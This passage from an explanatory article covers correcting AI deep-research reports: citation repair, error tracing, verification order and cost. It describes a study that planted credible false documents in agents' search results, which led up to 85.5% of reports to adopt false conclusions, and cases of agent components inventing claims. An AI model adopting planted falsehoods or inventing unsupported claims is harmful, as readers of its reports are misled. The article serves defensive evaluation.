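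In a separate test with longer briefs, Chaganti gave the model 1,500 characters of each source while drafting, instead of 400. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%, and the share of expected sources cited hardly changed. Because the briefs were longer, this result can't be compared directly with the repairs, and a larger model might behave differently. But when many citations fail in the same chapter, redrafting the chapter with more of each source in view may work better than repairing the citations one by one.

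For isolated errors, it makes sense to store citations in the critique with the replacement. The critique for chapter 3 of the bridge report would keep source 4 for the date and add source 9 for the cost.

### When the evidence itself is misleading

Everything so far assumes that the sources are right. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested what happens when they aren't. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote a false conclusion and generated credible-looking documents to support it. One set of documents describes a nonexistent feature of a chemistry program and claims that 92% of research groups use it. The researchers put the documents into the agents' search results, not on the public web.

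Adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from zero to 54.7%, averaged across two agent frameworks with three models each. Adding as many as four more made little difference.

Zhu and colleagues then added a refinement agent that works on the finished report:

1. It identifies the claims that matter to the conclusion.
2. It searches for evidence on each one.
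3. It keeps supported claims, corrects contradicted ones, and qualifies or removes the rest.
4. It preserves the report's structure.

They compared it with an instruction, given before the research, to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources. The ranges below cover the three models in DeerFlow, one of the frameworks, with up to three misleading documents per task.

| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
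| --- | --- |
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37% to 57% |
| Refinement agent afterwards | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

The refinement agent helped, but in its weakest result more than half of the reports still endorsed something false. It used the same model as the original agent and searched the same collection, where it could find the misleading document again and mark the claim as supported. With Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences (62%) was worse than using either alone (57% and 58%). The measure counts only false conclusions, so it doesn't show how much sound content the refinement agent removed.

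A direct check of the source seems more promising. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models with web search all judged misleading, and those five included the three models that the agents ran on. So those three could recognize the falsehoods when they were asked about a document by itself and could search the ordinary web. For the few sources that a report's conclusions depend on, the checker should look for confirmation outside the material the agent collected.

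New sources found during correction need the same scrutiny. When the misleading documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted the false conclusion. When they appeared just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% did, probably because the agent did no further research that might have challenged them. A correction system that searches for new evidence also adds it late, so it may run the same risk.

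### Editing the sentence or redoing the research

A deep research agent usually divides the work among a planner that writes an outline, a search component that condenses web pages, researchers that turn the results into notes with citations, and a writer that assembles the report. An unsupported sentence can originate at any of these stages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for identifying the stage where it originated.

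The method starts from a faulty sentence in the final report and compares it with the material the writer received. If the material doesn't support the sentence, the writer invented something. If it does, the method checks whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the writer carried them over. If the writer made no error, the method moves back to whichever component produced the supporting passage and repeats the test. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

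Hirsch and colleagues applied this to three open-source systems on 20 questions:

| System | Claims supported by their citations | Errors from the final writer | Errors that were inventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

The remaining MS-Agent errors came from a component that drafts the report's chapters. Nearly all the remaining AI-Q errors came from its researcher agents, and none came from its planner. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model than the writers in the other two systems, which probably explains why it invented so much.

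The origin of an error matters because it determines whether good evidence is already available:

| What went wrong | Example from the study | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The writer dropped a citation | A sentence about Warren Buffett's 1992 shareholder letter, which the notes had cited | Restore the citation |
| The writer added a claim | Parts of a sentence about Japanese consumers that the notes didn't support | Edit the sentence to match the notes |
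| The researcher cited the wrong source | Pension fund figures that came from a different document | Find the right source in the researcher's material |
| The researcher invented a claim | Commands for a cloud service that its documentation doesn't contain | Redo the research on that point |
| The search component invented a claim | A commitment by the US Space Force to share data | Read the original pages |

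In the last two cases, a critic that used the notes as evidence would find the claim supported. Editing can hide the problem. In the cloud example, the writer replaced the invented commands with a vaguer statement but kept the link to the real documentation, so the claim looked sound. Other sentences based on the same note are also suspect, so the system should check them before anyone edits the report.

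Nearly half of the AI-Q writer's errors (48%) were dropped citations, which are the easiest to repair. But the method traces backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so it can miss an earlier mistake. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled from their notes, but the tracing attributed only 14.8% of the final errors to them. So the system still has to read the cited page after restoring a citation. The diagnosis can also be wrong, since it matched human judgement on 76% of 50 sentences.

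Hirsch and colleagues used their findings to change AI-Q before it wrote its reports, and didn't test repairs to finished reports. Telling the writer not to use uncited information raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.6% on 50 questions. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages raised it to 69.7%. The standard errors are three to four points, so the true gains could be much smaller. But if the same component keeps causing errors, changing its instructions should take less work than correcting every report.

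### Order of work and cost

Checking every claim equally wastes effort on details that nobody will rely on. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, describe a more selective approach for a system that compares research reports. It verifies only claims that could affect its judgement, opens the cited pages first, and runs a limited search if those pages don't settle the question. The same approach suits correction:

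1. Check the claims that would change the conclusions or recommendations if they were wrong, then the other figures, names and dates in the summary.
2. Test the main sources behind those claims against evidence from outside the agent's collection.
3. Trace each failed claim to its origin, and redo any faulty research before editing.
4. Write one critique per fact, with all its locations, and apply the critiques to the same version of the report.
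5. Recheck each changed sentence, its citations and the claims that depend on it.

If time remains, the less important claims can follow, starting with a random sample to show whether a full check is worthwhile.

For the last step, *Paper Pilot* (2026) offers two useful rules from a system for writing scientific papers. The system audits changed content again whenever a revision adds a figure, method, comparison, citation or interpretation. It also rejects a revision, however small, that turns an assumption into a fact or removes a warning about uncertainty without approval.

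The whole report needs another check if its main conclusion has changed, if a source used in several chapters turns out to be unreliable, or if a model has rewritten the text freely. Otherwise, checking only the changed claims and the claims they affect takes far fewer verdicts. For a report with 150 claims and two rounds of correction, checking every claim at the start and after each round takes 450 verdicts. If each round changes ten claims and affects 20 others, checking only those 30 after each round reduces the total to 210.

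Limits on the evidence also control the cost, but they can be too tight for a long report. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of an editor that receives at most 2,400 characters from each source and 24,000 in total. The total allows only ten sources at the full 2,400 characters, so a report with 50 sources would need several passes over different sections. In the paper's examples, one edit corrected a fact and another made a report's attribution worse.

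Building a map of dependencies also takes a lot of computation up front. With LEDGER, each edit used about 1,500 tokens whether the document had 5,000 tokens or 100,000. But if the tool compares each unit with five to ten others, a report with 200 paragraphs needs between 1,000 and 2,000 comparisons before the first edit. For a handful of corrections, searching the existing list of claims should take far less computation. The map makes more sense for a report that people will keep updating.

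Generating a new report can cost less than any of this, but checking it costs more than generating it. Chen and colleagues estimated that one report from OpenAI's o3 agent costs $5 to $8 to generate.
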